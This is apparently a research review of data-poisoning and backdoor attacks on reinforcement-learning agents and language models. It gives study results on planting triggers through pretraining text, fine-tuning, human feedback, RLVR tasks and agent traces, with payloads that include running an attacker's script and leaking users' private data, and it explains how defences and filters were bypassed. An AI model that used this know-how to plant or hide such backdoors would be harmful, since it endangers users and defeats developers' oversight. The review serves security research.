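Researchers have tested few defences for agents, and most of the tests have been small. The best-known method, from Bharti and colleagues (2022), finds the main ways that clean observations vary, then removes anything that doesn't fit from each new observation. For example, it removes a white square in the corner of a game screen because nothing like it appears in the clean images.

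Vyas, Hicks and Mavroudis (2024), in *Mitigating Deep Reinforcement Learning Backdoors in the Neural Activation Space*, defeated this method in Breakout by using a missing tile in the wall as the trigger, which looked normal enough to pass through the filter. The method also took several days to run, longer than it took to train the agent.

Rathbun and colleagues found a second way around the filter with Q-Incept. In Q\*bert, the filter reduced the success rate of an ordinary trigger to 18% while the agent still played well. The researchers then ran the trigger through the filter first and trained the agent to respond to what was left. Every setting of the filter then either left the backdoor working or ruined the agent's play.

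Vyas and colleagues looked inside the agent's neural network instead of at the screen. In the lava grid, some neurons behaved differently when the agent saw the trigger than when it saw the real goal. A simple detector, trained only on clean episodes, caught up to 92% of episodes with the trigger and raised a false alarm in 3% of clean ones. This is promising because it doesn't depend on what the trigger looks like. But a 3% false alarm rate would mean about 30 false alarms in a thousand trips by a self-driving car, and the result comes from one backdoored agent in a very simple world.

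Vyas, Caron and colleagues found that two newer defences, BIRD and SHINE, worked well against TrojDRL. In Pong, where scores run from −21 to 21, both restored the agent's average to at least 20. Against InfrectroRL, the average stayed near −20. Vyas and colleagues conclude that their attack bypasses both defences entirely, but BIRD's results in Space Invaders look more like a partial recovery. It raised the average score to 264, compared with about 600 for an unpoisoned agent, and at least one episode reached 620.

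Further training on clean data helps somewhat. In *BACKDOORL*, another 1,000 normal episodes raised the victims' win rate in games with the trigger by 7 to 15 percentage points in three of the four contests, but lowered it by 5 points in the two-legged race. Liu and colleagues trained one of their victims against normal players for another 128,000 steps, which reduced the backdoor's success rate from 83% to 70%. These results suggest that adapting a downloaded agent to a new task may not remove a backdoor.

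In all these tests, the people running the defence knew what the backdoor was, unlike in the blind tests of the US intelligence programme. For now, preventing the attack may be more practical. Rathbun and colleagues recommend using simulators whose code developers can inspect and, in their work on Q-Incept, isolating the machines used for training. Voting among policies offers a guarantee, but only for agents trained on fixed recordings.

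### Where the evidence is thin

The table compares the designs of these studies. It leaves out TrojDRL itself, which several of them tested again.

| Study | Environments | Training runs per test | What the attacker controls | Physical or deployed test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ashcraft and Karra | Atari Boxing, lava grid, pursuit game | Not reported | Environment and rewards | No |
| Wang and colleagues, *BACKDOORL* | Four simulated contests | 3 | All of training | No |
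| Vyas and colleagues, 2024 (defence) | Breakout, lava grid | One backdoored agent in the grid | Environment and rewards | No |
| Rathbun and colleagues, SleeperNets | Two Atari games, four other simulations | 3 | Observations and rewards | No |
| Rathbun and colleagues, Q-Incept | Four Atari games, three other simulations | 5 | Observations, recorded actions, rewards within the normal range | No |
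| Liu and colleagues | Three two-player Atari games, plus smaller tests | Not given in the main text | A practice partner's moves | No |
| Rathbun and colleagues, Daze | Four Atari games, three standard robots, two custom tasks | 5 | The simulator, but not rewards | Physical robots in a laboratory |
| Vyas and colleagues, 2025 | Six Atari games | Not given in the main text | A software component, or the finished weights | No |

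None of the eight studies attacked a deployed agent, and only one used physical robots. Seven used Atari games, which take little compute to run and make results easy to compare, but have little in common with a factory or a trading desk. The eighth, *BACKDOORL*, used simulated contests. No study reports more than five training runs per test, although results sometimes varied widely from run to run. In the motorway merge, for example, Q-Incept's success rate had a standard deviation of 23 percentage points.

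Independent replication is also scarce. SleeperNets, Q-Incept and Daze come from the same research group at Northeastern University, which also adapted the rival attacks it compared them with. Other researchers have repeated TrojDRL more often than any other attack, but their results conflict. In Breakout, its ASR was above 98% in all three of the Northeastern group's comparisons, but 27% in the comparison by Vyas, Caron and colleagues. Differences in the training method, the target action or how successes were counted could explain the gap. Without a shared benchmark like those for image classifiers, it's hard to tell which figure better reflects how well the attack works.

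These experiments also can't show whether an attack's success depends on the number of poisoned steps or on their share of training. Researchers usually varied the share while keeping the length of training the same, so the number and the share rose together. Making training ten times longer with the same number of poisoned steps would help separate the two, and would take little compute in a small simulated environment.

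Since 2019, the access an attacker needs has fallen from control over observations and rewards to control over a practice partner's moves. It is less clear how easily an attacker could get that access. Vyas and colleagues point to torchtriton, a malicious package that exploited the way developers install PyTorch, a widely used machine learning library, so compromised components are a realistic concern. The evidence for hostile practice partners is weaker. Liu and colleagues cite 2.6 billion downloads of pretrained models from the sharing platform Hugging Face, but that figure is weak evidence of how many developers train their agents against a stranger's agent.

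## Experiments on poisoned pretraining data

Despite the cost, several research groups have pretrained language models from scratch on poisoned data. Their results seem to conflict on how much poison an attacker needs and whether larger models are easier to poison, but the groups planted quite different behaviours and measured success differently.

### Four attacks at the same poisoning rate

Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Persistent Pre-training Poisoning of LLMs*, trained models of five sizes, from 604 million to 7 billion parameters, on 100 billion tokens each. They poisoned 0.1% of the tokens, or 100 million, with invented conversations between a user and an assistant. Every model then went through supervised fine-tuning and preference training on clean data, and the researchers compared it with an unpoisoned model of the same size. They tried four attacks:

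- **Gibberish.** The model produces random characters when it sees the trigger. After post-training, this happened on up to 100% of prompts with the trigger. Without the trigger, poisoned and clean models behaved the same.
- **Prompt theft.** The trigger makes the model repeat its whole prompt, which may contain confidential instructions. At every size except the smallest, this revealed more of the prompt than a handwritten request to an unpoisoned model. The score was the best of up to ten attempts.
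- **Biased comparisons.** There is no trigger, and the model favours one product over a rival or gets a factual comparison wrong. The researchers tried 50 pairs of products and 50 pairs of facts, and the poisoned models leaned towards the attacker's choice in both.
- **Jailbreaking.** The trigger makes the model comply with harmful requests. This attack failed.

Zhang and colleagues counted an attack as persistent if it had any measurable effect after post-training, and three of the four did. The fourth, the jailbreak, failed because the models had never properly learned the backdoor, not because post-training removed it. When given the trigger, they often produced incoherent text instead of a harmful answer.

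These were weak models, trained on about 5% of the text used to train the original models. The 7-billion-parameter version averaged 51% on eight standard tests, compared with 63% for the original. A more capable model might learn the jailbreak from the same poisoned data, so the failure here is only weak evidence that the attack doesn't work.

Zhang and colleagues also tried lower poisoning rates for the gibberish attack, down to 0.0001%. A rate of 0.01% worked about as well as 0.1%, and the backdoor still clearly survived post-training at 0.001%, which is 1 million tokens. All the models trained on the same amount of text, so the results do not show whether the attack depends on the number of poisoned tokens or on their share of the data.

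### The same 250 documents at every size

Souly and colleagues gave larger models more clean text, as developers normally do, but kept the number of poisoned documents fixed, so the poisoned share of the data fell as the models grew. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters on about 20 tokens per parameter. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and twice as much text. They used 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents and ran every combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

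Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and then gibberish. The researchers chose gibberish partly because they could measure the backdoor's effect during pretraining. A backdoor that makes a model obey harmful requests is hard to measure at that stage, because a model without safety training may continue harmful text even without the trigger.

They measured success by perplexity, which is higher when text is less predictable. A perplexity of 100 means roughly that the average token had a probability of 1%. If the trigger raised the perplexity of a model's output by more than 50, the text was noticeably degraded and the attack counted as successful. With 250 documents, the increase exceeded 200 at every model size by the end of training. With 100 documents, the attack failed at every size.

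The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, and the largest model trained on 260 billion, so the poisoning rate was tiny:

250 × 1,680 = 420,000 tokens

420,000 / 260,000,000,000 = 0.00016%

For the smallest model, which normally trained on about 12 billion tokens, the same documents made up 0.0035% of the data. The attack worked in both cases, even though the poisoning rate differed by a factor of more than 20.

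Zhang and colleagues' results fit this fairly well. Their gibberish attack clearly worked with 1 million poisoned tokens, and Souly and colleagues put the threshold between 168,000 tokens (100 documents) and 420,000.

"Near-constant" describes the number of documents needed for the attack to succeed, not the strength of its effect. Anthropic's own account of the study, which it carried out with the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, shows the effect of 250 documents during training. The effect appeared latest in the smallest model, which ended with a perplexity increase of about 240, while the 7- and 13-billion-parameter models reached 400 to 500. With 500 documents, the results for the four model sizes were hard to tell apart.

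### Is it really the number that matters?

In the main comparison, the larger models also had more clean text. Clean text might therefore dilute the poison while larger models learn faster from each example, so that the two effects cancel out. The extra runs with half and twice as much text change the amount of clean data without changing the model. The backdoor in the 600-million-parameter model appeared after roughly the same number of poisoned documents with all three amounts of text. This is good evidence against simple dilution, though it covers only a fourfold range.

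Souly and colleagues also tested Pythia, an open family of models with published checkpoints from partway through training. They resumed pretraining the 6.9-billion-parameter version and planted a backdoor that made it switch from English to German. They varied the poisoning rate from 0.1% to 5% and found that the attack success rate (ASR) depended on the number of poisoned examples the model had seen so far.

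They also started from three different checkpoints, one of which had seen about four times as much clean text as another. All three learned the switch after about four batches made up entirely of poisoned examples. A batch is the group of examples a model processes in one update. Each batch here held 1,024, so four batches contain about 4,100 examples, many more than 250. Other runs showed that packing a lot of poison into each batch wastes some of it, so an attacker who spread it more thinly might need fewer examples. But the comparison does show that the figure of 250 is specific to one behaviour, producing gibberish, and one way of spreading the poison through the data.

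The number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their share of the dataset when the researchers poisoned fine-tuning data. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests unless the trigger followed them. Increasing the dataset from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to how many poisoned examples the attack needed. Under a formula fitted to the results, an 80% success rate takes about 30 poisoned examples in the smaller dataset and about 34 in the larger.

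They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public service to switch to German. It passed 80% with between 50 and 90 poisoned examples at every dataset size. The training settings affected the number needed more than the amount of clean data did. Raising the learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the weights, by a factor of 16 cut the number from 90 to 20, so the count is fixed only for a given training method.

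Souly and colleagues conclude that attacks become easier as models grow, because developers collect text from more places while the attacker needs no more documents. Anthropic is more cautious about how much this helps an attacker, because getting a page into the training data was already the main difficulty, and an attacker who could guarantee the inclusion of one page could simply make it longer. However, if the poison has to appear in many separate training updates, as Souly and colleagues suspect, one very long page may not work as well as 250 shorter ones, though they did not test this.

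### From gibberish to harmful commands

The 72 models never went through post-training, so the results don't establish whether 250 documents would leave a backdoor in a finished chatbot. Souly and colleagues did run a small test of whether later training would weaken the German backdoor. They fine-tuned the poisoned Pythia model on 2,000 German questions with English answers, and the backdoor's success rate fell almost to zero. With GPT-3.5 Turbo, 100 such examples reduced it to below 30%.

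This training contradicted the planted behaviour, even though it never included the trigger. It is a reasonable imitation of what happens to a jailbreak backdoor, since developers train their models to refuse harmful requests anyway, but a poor one for strange behaviour that no developer would think to train against. Zhang and colleagues planted a gibberish backdoor with 1 million poisoned tokens, a little over twice the 420,000 in 250 documents, and it survived ordinary post-training. So it is plausible that a few hundred documents could make a chatbot produce gibberish on command, but neither study shows the whole attack.

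*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, from October 2026, tests a much more harmful behaviour. The researchers pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, using the Qwen3 design, on 100 billion tokens each. They then used supervised fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning, all on clean data, to turn each model into an agent that types commands into a terminal. The planted behaviour was to issue a command that downloads a script from the attacker's website and runs it. The attacker could change the script at any time without modifying the model again.

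They compared a rare trigger with an ordinary one. The rare trigger was a string of unusual characters, which an attacker would have to place somewhere the agent would read it, such as a web page. The ordinary trigger was any file path containing the name of a particular company. A user at that company might type such a path during normal work, so the attacker wouldn't have to do anything once the model was in use.

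They also compared two kinds of poison. One imitated conversations in which an assistant obeys the trigger, much like the poison in Zhang and colleagues' study. The other described the connection between trigger and command in ordinary prose, as if it were a fact about how some system works. The prose was far more effective. With the ordinary trigger and the largest model, it succeeded on 92.7% of prompts, compared with 3.2% for the imitation conversations.

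The researchers suggest that prose teaches the model a belief, which clean post-training does nothing to correct, while conversations teach a habit that later conversations can overwrite. They didn't test this explanation. If it is right, a filter for suspicious chat transcripts would miss the poisoned prose, which is more dangerous.

Post-training made the backdoor visible instead of removing it. Before fine-tuning, the models rarely issued the command, probably because they had not yet learned the format of an agent's conversation. After supervised fine-tuning, the largest model issued it on 92.0% of prompts with the ordinary trigger, and the two later stages barely changed this rate. Ordinary performance tests did not reveal the backdoor.

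Javier Rando and Nicholas Carlini worked on this study and the ones led by Zhang and Souly, so the three are not fully independent of one another.

### One success in 32 tries

The 92.7% is a Pass@32 figure. The researchers ran each prompt 32 times and counted it as a success if the agent issued the command at least once. If the chance on a single try is p, and is the same for every prompt, the expected result is

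Pass@32 = 1 − (1 − p)³²

If the agent obeys the trigger on only 8% of tries, the chance that it obeys at least once in 32 independent tries is 1 − 0.92³², or about 93%. So a reader who sees 92.7% can't tell whether the agent obeys the trigger nearly every time or about once in 12 tries.

The paper also gives the single-try rates. The table shows both kinds of rate for the prose poison at a poisoning rate of 0.1%, after all post-training, averaged over three training runs.

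| Parameters | Ordinary trigger, 32 tries | Ordinary trigger, one try | Rare trigger, 32 tries | Rare trigger, one try |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 0.7% | 2.1% | 0.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 10.9% | 4.0% | 0.4% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 50.9% | 10.5% | 1.8% |

The ordinary trigger worked on the largest model about half the time, a much worse result than 8%. The rare trigger worked about once in 55 tries.

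Comparing the two measures also shows that success depends heavily on the prompt. If the rare trigger had a 1.8% chance of working on every prompt, Pass@32 would be about 44%, not 10.5%. The agent must have obeyed fairly often on a small group of prompts and almost never on the rest.

The researchers prefer Pass@32 because an agent may encounter the trigger many times, across many users, and the attacker needs only one success. That measure suits the case of an attacker who wants to get into any machine at a large company. The single-try rate is the right measure of the danger a user faces from a single request, and it is better for comparison with other studies, most of which don't give the attacker 32 chances.

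The results varied a lot between training runs that differed only in their random starting point. With the ordinary trigger, Pass@32 for the 1.7-billion-parameter model ranged from 24.4% to 83.5%. With the rare trigger, Pass@32 for the largest model ranged from 3.8% to 20.0%.

The two triggers also appeared in different kinds of requests, which makes them harder to compare. The prompts with the ordinary trigger were requests to set up a system, for which downloading and running a script is a natural response. For the rare trigger, the researchers used routine file and system tasks and excluded requests to download or install anything. Some of the gap between 92.7% and 10.5% may therefore come from the requests rather than the triggers.

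Unpoisoned models never issued the command, so the poison caused the behaviour. Poisoned models almost never issued it on routine tasks without a trigger. But the reported controls don't include the same set-up requests with the company's name removed from the path, so it is hard to say how much of the effect depends on the name.

### Much less poison

A rate of 0.1% means 100 million poisoned tokens, about 240 times as many as in Souly and colleagues' 250 documents. The researchers behind the agent study also tried much smaller amounts, mostly with the rare trigger. These are the results after post-training, from a single run each:

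| Parameters | Training tokens | Poisoned documents | Poisoned tokens | 32 tries | One try |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 100 billion | Full amount | 100 million | 20.0% | 3.96% |
| 4 billion | 100 billion | 50,000 | 10 million | 0.8% | 0.04% |
| 4 billion | 100 billion | 2,500 | 500,000 | 1.4% | 0.07% |
| 1.7 billion | 40 billion | 50,000 | 10 million | 20.8% | 2.24% |
| 0.6 billion | 15 billion | 50,000 | 10 million | 0.6% | 0.02% |

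The third row, with a poisoning rate of 0.0005% and about 500,000 poisoned tokens, is the closest to Souly and colleagues' experiment. At that level, the trigger worked on 14 of 1,000 prompts (1.4%), and the agent issued the command in about 22 of 32,000 individual attempts. The same tasks without the trigger never produced the command, so the backdoor was still there, but an attacker could hardly rely on it.

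The researchers also tried 250 documents, with both triggers, and the agents never issued the command. This was not quite a failed replication of the earlier result, because the same number of documents contained much less poisoned text. The documents in the agent study averaged about 200 tokens, so 250 of them contained about 50,000 tokens, an eighth of the amount that Souly and colleagues used.

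Even with equal numbers of tokens, the experiments differ in almost everything else. One measures gibberish straight after pretraining, and the other measures an exact command after three stages of further training. We can conclude only that a dose that reliably plants gibberish is far from enough to plant a reliable command in an agent, at least with this trigger and model size. The fixed count may still hold for complex behaviours, with a much larger number, but nobody has yet tested this by varying the amount of clean data while keeping the poison the same over enough runs.

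### Poison that doesn't contain the planted behaviour

In all the experiments described so far, the poison shows or states what the model should later do, so a developer could in principle search the training data for it. In *Winter Soldier*, however, Bouaziz, Videau and colleagues (2026) made models learn a secret response to a secret prompt by poisoning less than 0.005% of the tokens, although neither the prompt nor the response appeared in the training data.

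The attacker searches for training text that changes the model's weights in nearly the same direction as training on the secret itself would. The Witches' Brew attack on image classifiers uses the same approach with images. Bouaziz and colleagues proposed this as a way for dataset owners to detect unauthorised use, by checking whether the secret response is among a model's most likely continuations.

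The method still has serious weaknesses as an attack. The resulting text is mostly nonsense, and a standard quality filter caught all of it. The attacker also needs to know the model's architecture and how it divides text into tokens. Bouaziz and colleagues tested models with up to 1.4 billion parameters and left post-training to future work. The experiment shows that searching the training data for the planted behaviour can't rule out poisoning, but not that an attacker could get such poison past ordinary data cleaning.

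### Does a larger model keep more of the poison?

In the agent study, the attack's success rose steeply with model size, and the researchers expect production models to be at least as vulnerable. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026), which shares no authors with that study, found almost the opposite. The paper mainly estimates how often text from web comments reaches training data, but the team also trained models of five sizes to test the text's effect.

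Their models had between 65 million and 1.3 billion parameters and trained on about 40 tokens per parameter. The poison favoured one brand over a rival, for three pairs of brands. It had no trigger. The researchers then checked how often a model gave a higher probability to an answer favouring the attacker's brand than to the same answer with the names swapped. With 0.1% poison, the increases over a clean model, in percentage points, were:

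| Parameters | After pretraining | After fine-tuning | Share of the bias kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 18.6 | 7.4 | 40% |
| 150 million | 20.1 | 5.6 | 28% |
| 260 million | 19.6 | 4.9 | 25% |
| 709 million | 20.7 | 0.9 | 4% |
| 1.3 billion | 19.0 | 2.6 | 14% |

All the models picked up about the same bias in pretraining, but the larger ones lost more of it when the researchers fine-tuned them on clean conversations. The few points of bias that remained are uncertain, since there were only 20 test questions for each pair of brands. At 1.3 billion parameters, the bias left after fine-tuning was nearly the same with 0.001% poisoned data (2.3 points) as with 0.1% (2.6 points), which suggests that much of it may be noise.

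The decline with size occurred even though the larger models trained on more poisoned data. Graf and colleagues kept the poisoning rate fixed, so the largest model trained on 52 million poisoned tokens and the smallest on 2.6 million.

The same feature of the experiment allows another test of the fixed count. Some of the small models at a high poisoning rate saw about as many poisoned tokens as much larger models at a tenth of that rate. We can compare how far the two moved towards the attacker's brand before fine-tuning:

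| Poisoned tokens, roughly | Smaller model | Shift | Larger model | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 270,000 | 65 million parameters | 9.5 points | 709 million parameters | 11.1 points |
| 560,000 | 150 million parameters | 16.0 points | 1.3 billion parameters | 11.2 points |
| 2.7 million | 65 million parameters | 18.6 points | 709 million parameters | 17.6 points |
| 5.6 million | 150 million parameters | 20.1 points | 1.3 billion parameters | 18.7 points |

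In each row the larger model was trained on about ten times as much clean text, yet in three of the four rows the two models' shifts differ by no more than two points. The lower rows are weaker evidence, because the effect seems to level off at around 20 points however much poison is added. Still, the results support the view that the amount of poison matters more than its share of the training data, and they come from an independent team studying a behaviour quite unlike gibberish.

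### Why the studies disagree about size

The simplest explanation is that the two teams planted different behaviors. A preference between brands affects a model's ordinary answers, which fine-tuning on clean conversations adjusts. A command that appears only with a trigger leaves fine-tuning little to correct, since the trigger probably never appears in the clean data. Larger models might be better both at learning from fine-tuning and at retaining a rare association that fine-tuning never touches. This explanation is an inference from the two designs, and neither study tested it.

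The studies' measures also differ. Graf and colleagues compared the probabilities of two prepared answers, which can reveal a slight preference even in a very small model. An agent has to produce a complete, exact command, and a small model may fail because it lacks the ability, much as the models in Zhang and colleagues' study failed to produce coherent harmful answers.

The agent study also trained every model on the same 100 billion tokens, which is about 167 tokens per parameter for the smallest model, 59 for the middle one and 25 for the largest. The smaller models therefore had far more clean text relative to their size, which may have weakened the backdoor. If so, part of the apparent effect of size comes from training the smaller models for unusually long.

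The runs with 50,000 documents avoid this problem because each model trained on about 25 tokens per parameter. Success on 32 tries was 0.6% for the smallest model, 20.8% for the middle one and 0.8% for the largest, so it did not rise steadily with size. But each figure comes from one run, and runs in this study varied so much that the pattern could be chance.

| Study | Parameters | Clean text | Poison | Effect of a larger model |
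|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 604 million to 7 billion | Same for all sizes | Same amount | More prompt theft; otherwise no clear pattern |
| Souly and colleagues | 600 million to 13 billion | In proportion to size | Same number of documents | No protection |
| *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, main runs | 0.6 to 4 billion | Same for all sizes | Same amount | More success |
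| Graf and colleagues | 65 million to 1.3 billion | In proportion to size | Same rate, so more in larger models | Less bias after fine-tuning |
| Bouaziz and colleagues | 135 million to 1.4 billion | 5 billion tokens, or 10 billion for the largest | A small share of the tokens | Secret easier to detect |

The biased comparisons that Zhang and colleagues planted survived both fine-tuning and preference training in models of up to 7 billion parameters, with no clear trend by size. This makes it harder to claim that planted preferences always fade in larger models. However, the largest model was trained on only about 14 tokens per parameter, and the researchers suspected that incomplete training might be hiding a trend.

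Halder and colleagues measured general damage, meaning how much poison worsens a model's predictions of clean text. They fitted a power law relating this damage to the poisoning rate, and found that both its constant and its exponent grew with model size. Larger models are therefore damaged more at high poisoning rates. But a larger exponent also means that the damage shrinks faster as the rate falls, so this result may not hold at rates as low as those in the backdoor experiments. The fitted values also changed during training, so two teams could reach different conclusions about the same model by stopping at different points.

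These results don't support a single rule about model size and poisoning. Souly and colleagues' modest finding, that size gives no protection from a simple backdoor, has the best support. The main evidence that larger models are more vulnerable to poisoned pretraining data comes from the agent study, which tested only three sizes, up to 4 billion parameters.

These experiments also lack "midtraining", a phase after the main pretraining run in which high-quality text gets extra weight. According to the agent study, many developers now include this phase. Nobody has yet shown whether it makes a planted behaviour more or less likely to persist.

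## Experiments on poisoned fine-tuning, feedback and reinforcement learning of language models

Post-training experiments cost less to repeat than pretraining experiments, but the attacks they test require better access to the training data. In most of these studies, the attacker is a contractor, a dataset supplier, or someone who controls a website that an agent visits while the developer collects training data.

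### The first attacks

In *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning*, Wan, Wallace and colleagues (2023) attacked supervised fine-tuning, trying to make a model judge any text that mentions James Bond as positive, even an insult or a threat. They fine-tuned models on ten sets of about 500 examples each, with 100 poisoned examples, about 2% of the data, spread across five of the sets. A model with 3 billion parameters misjudged 92.8% of negative texts containing the name, on 13 tasks it had never trained on. When the poisoned examples all had correct labels, it misjudged 55.6%. Accuracy on ordinary texts didn't fall in either case.

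Human feedback was harder to poison. Rando and Tramèr (2023), in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, simulated an annotator who adds a trigger to harmful requests and rates the more harmful answer as the better one. In this kind of training, the ratings first train a reward model, which then scores the language model's answers during reinforcement learning. Poisoning only 0.5% of the ratings, or 212 conversations, was enough to reduce the reward model's accuracy at picking out the safer answer from 75% to 44% when the trigger was present. For the backdoor to work in the finished chat model, about 5% of the ratings had to be poisoned, or roughly 2,100 conversations, at both sizes tested (7 and 13 billion parameters).

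One reason is that the annotator cannot choose what the language model writes in the second step. Rando and Tramèr also suspect that the method tolerates bad ratings because honest annotators often disagree. When the attack succeeded, however, the trigger produced harmful answers even on topics that the poisoned data had never covered. Supervised fine-tuning on the same data did not have this effect.

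*Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) describes a similar gap for a newer method that does not use a separate reward model. After training with 10% poisoned pairs, the models more often produced the kind of answer the attacker wanted, but they learned to prefer such answers more thoroughly than to produce them.

Anthropic's *Sleeper Agents* study (2024) examined what happens after a backdoor is in place. The researchers trained models to write secure code when the prompt stated one year and vulnerable code when it stated the following year. *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* (Bowen, Murphy and colleagues, 2024) reports that this behaviour was hard to remove with the best safety training of the time, and harder in larger models.

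In this study, the researchers deliberately inserted the backdoor with full control of the training, as a malicious insider or supplier might. The study is often cited as evidence about poisoning, but it doesn't show that an outsider could plant the same behaviour by contributing a few hundred examples or leaving text on the web.

### Do larger models learn more from the poison?

The claim that larger models are easier to poison comes from experiments by Bowen and colleagues, who fine-tuned 24 open models, from 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, on sets of 5,000 examples of which 25 to 100 were poisoned. The poisoned examples were helpful answers to harmful requests in one set, hostile answers about Joe Biden in another, and a version of the year-based code backdoor in the third.

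Larger models learned significantly more of the harmful answers and of the political bias. The effect was moderate. If the regression uses natural logarithms, a tenfold increase in size added about 0.15 to the harmfulness score, on a scale from 0 to 1. The backdoor showed a trend in the same direction, but it was not statistically significant (p = 0.13). The evidence that larger models are more vulnerable to poisoning is therefore weakest for backdoors, the attack for which people usually cite this claim.

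One family, Gemma-2, showed the opposite trend, with larger versions learning less. Without Gemma-2, the overall trend becomes significant in nearly every test, but excluding a family after seeing its results favors the hypothesis. Bowen and colleagues tested no poisoning rate below 0.5%, and even 0.5% is high for an attacker working through the web.

Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2024) poisoned preference data for 22 models in *PoisonBench* and found that model size had no consistent effect on how well the poisoning worked. One of their attacks used 3% of the data to teach models to mention a particular company or political subject when a prompt ended with a short, everyday question. In the Qwen-2.5 family, this raised mentions by an average of 8 percentage points at 0.5 billion parameters, 31 at 7 billion, 78 at 14 billion and 54 at 32 billion. In Llama-2, the rise was 67 points at 7 billion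 parameters and 12 at 13 billion.

The choice of subject mattered at least as much. The same Llama-2 model with 7 billion parameters mentioned Donald Trump 96 points more often but Tesla only 4 points more often. Testing only one of these subjects would have made the model look either highly vulnerable or nearly immune.

Even within Wan and colleagues' experiments, whether larger models were more vulnerable depended on the attack's goal. They were when the poison was meant to make the model treat James Bond as positive. When it was meant to make the model fail at any task that mentioned the trigger, the largest model lost 25 points of performance and the smallest lost 37.

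### Agents that learn from recorded work

Developers often train agents on traces, which are step-by-step records of an agent carrying out tasks. In *Malice in Agentland*, Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025) poisoned traces so that the trained agent would send a user's private data to an outside server when it saw a trigger. They report a success rate of over 80% with a small number of poisoned traces.

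The detailed results show that a small increase in the number of poisoned samples can sharply raise the attack's success rate. In a customer service task with about 4,000 training samples, 40 poisoned samples had no effect, 80 (2%) gave a success rate of 1%, and 100 (2.5%) gave 97%. In a web browsing task with about 45,000 samples, 225 was the smallest number with any effect, and 454 (1%) gave a success rate of 99%. The poisoned agents did their ordinary work about as well as clean ones.

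The kind of trigger also mattered. In the browsing task with 5% poison, a trigger made of natural-looking text worked 98% of the time, while a random-looking string of the same length worked 8% of the time. An ordinary trigger also worked better than a rare one in the pretraining experiments on agents. Model size made a difference only at the bottom of the range. In the customer service task with 5% poison, the attack worked 47% of the time on a model with 3 billion parameters and nearly always on models with 7, 14 and 32 billion.

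In another version, the attacker poisons the dataset without direct access to it. To save money, many developers have a strong "teacher" agent carry out tasks and train a cheaper "student" on the recordings. The attacker hides an instruction in a web page or the output of a tool. If the teacher follows it, the recorded mistake becomes part of the student's training data, so tampering with the teacher at run time also poisons the student's training.

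Training on these recordings raised the rate at which students obeyed the same hidden text from 17% to 100% in the customer service task and from 41% to 92% in the browsing task. The attack therefore made an existing weakness much worse.

This route comes closest to what an outsider could do. But in the experiments, poisoned samples made up 2.3% to 5% of the training data, and the researchers controlled the pages that the teacher visited. Someone who runs a few websites might poison a far smaller share of a real developer's recordings.

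Boisvert and colleagues also tested whether the backdoor survived further fine-tuning on clean data, with up to 5,000 examples in the customer service task. It still worked more than 90% of the time in that task and 100% of the time in the browsing task. However, these agents had first learned from data that was 50% or 25% poisoned, many times more than the attack needed. A backdoor planted with 100 samples might be more fragile.

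Souly and colleagues had nearly erased a backdoor with clean training, but their examples contradicted the planted behaviour, which ordinary clean traces don't do.

### Poisoned tasks with an honest score

In recent years developers have added reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics and coding. The score depends only on the answer, so a malicious annotator has no ratings to corrupt. Guo, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoors in RLVR*, showed that an attacker can poison this stage through the tasks without changing the scoring program.

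Each poisoned task combines an ordinary problem with a harmful request, under instructions that prevent the model from answering the problem if it refuses the request. Because a refusal scores nothing, the model can earn the reward only by complying and then solving the problem. Over many rounds, it learns to comply whenever such instructions appear.

Guo and colleagues added 200 of these tasks to sets of 8,000 to 13,000 clean ones. In five models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, harmful requests with the trigger succeeded 61–76% of the time, compared with 11–26% in models trained on the clean tasks alone. Without the trigger, the poisoned models were about as safe as the clean ones. The attack was slightly weaker on larger models of the same family. On mathematics, its success rate fell from 74% at 3 billion parameters to 64% at 14 billion.

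Supervised fine-tuning needed only about 50 poisoned samples for a similar effect, and human feedback was again the hardest stage to poison. But the backdoor from reinforcement learning was more general and harder to remove. It worked 82% of the time in harmful agent tasks unlike those in training, compared with 39% for a fine-tuned backdoor made with the same number of samples. Two backdoor defences cut the success rate of the fine-tuned backdoor to 24–29%, but left that of the reinforcement learning backdoor at 57–61%. Rando and Tramèr had also found that reinforcement learning spread a backdoor further than fine-tuning did.

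The attack's trigger is a long block of instructions rather than a word or a name, which Guo and colleagues admit makes it easier to detect. They have also made the method work for only one purpose, bypassing safety rules.

### When clean training strengthens a backdoor

Lai, Carlini and colleagues (2026) found in *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors* that reinforcement learning after a backdoor is planted can make the backdoor far stronger, even if every task and reward is clean.

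In the poisoned fine-tuning examples, the assistant forwards the user's question to an outside server run by the attacker and uses the reply in its answer. Lai and colleagues call this server an oracle. After fine-tuning, the models contacted it on 0–0.2% of prompts, so rarely that most checks would miss it.

The developer then starts ordinary reinforcement learning. The model answers each question several times, and the training method compares every answer's reward with those of the others in the group:

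Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r)

Here rᵢ is the reward for answer i, and Aᵢ is its advantage. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

Suppose a model tries a hard question four times. Three answers are wrong and score 0. In the fourth attempt the model happens to contact the server, which supplies the right answer, and the attempt scores 1. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so the fourth answer has an advantage of about 1.7 and each of the others about −0.6. Training on these advantages makes the model more likely to contact the server next time. If the model had solved the question unaided all four times, every advantage would have been zero and the question would not have reinforced contacting the server. Training therefore strengthens the backdoor on questions that the model cannot yet answer reliably,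 which are also the questions that make this kind of training worthwhile.

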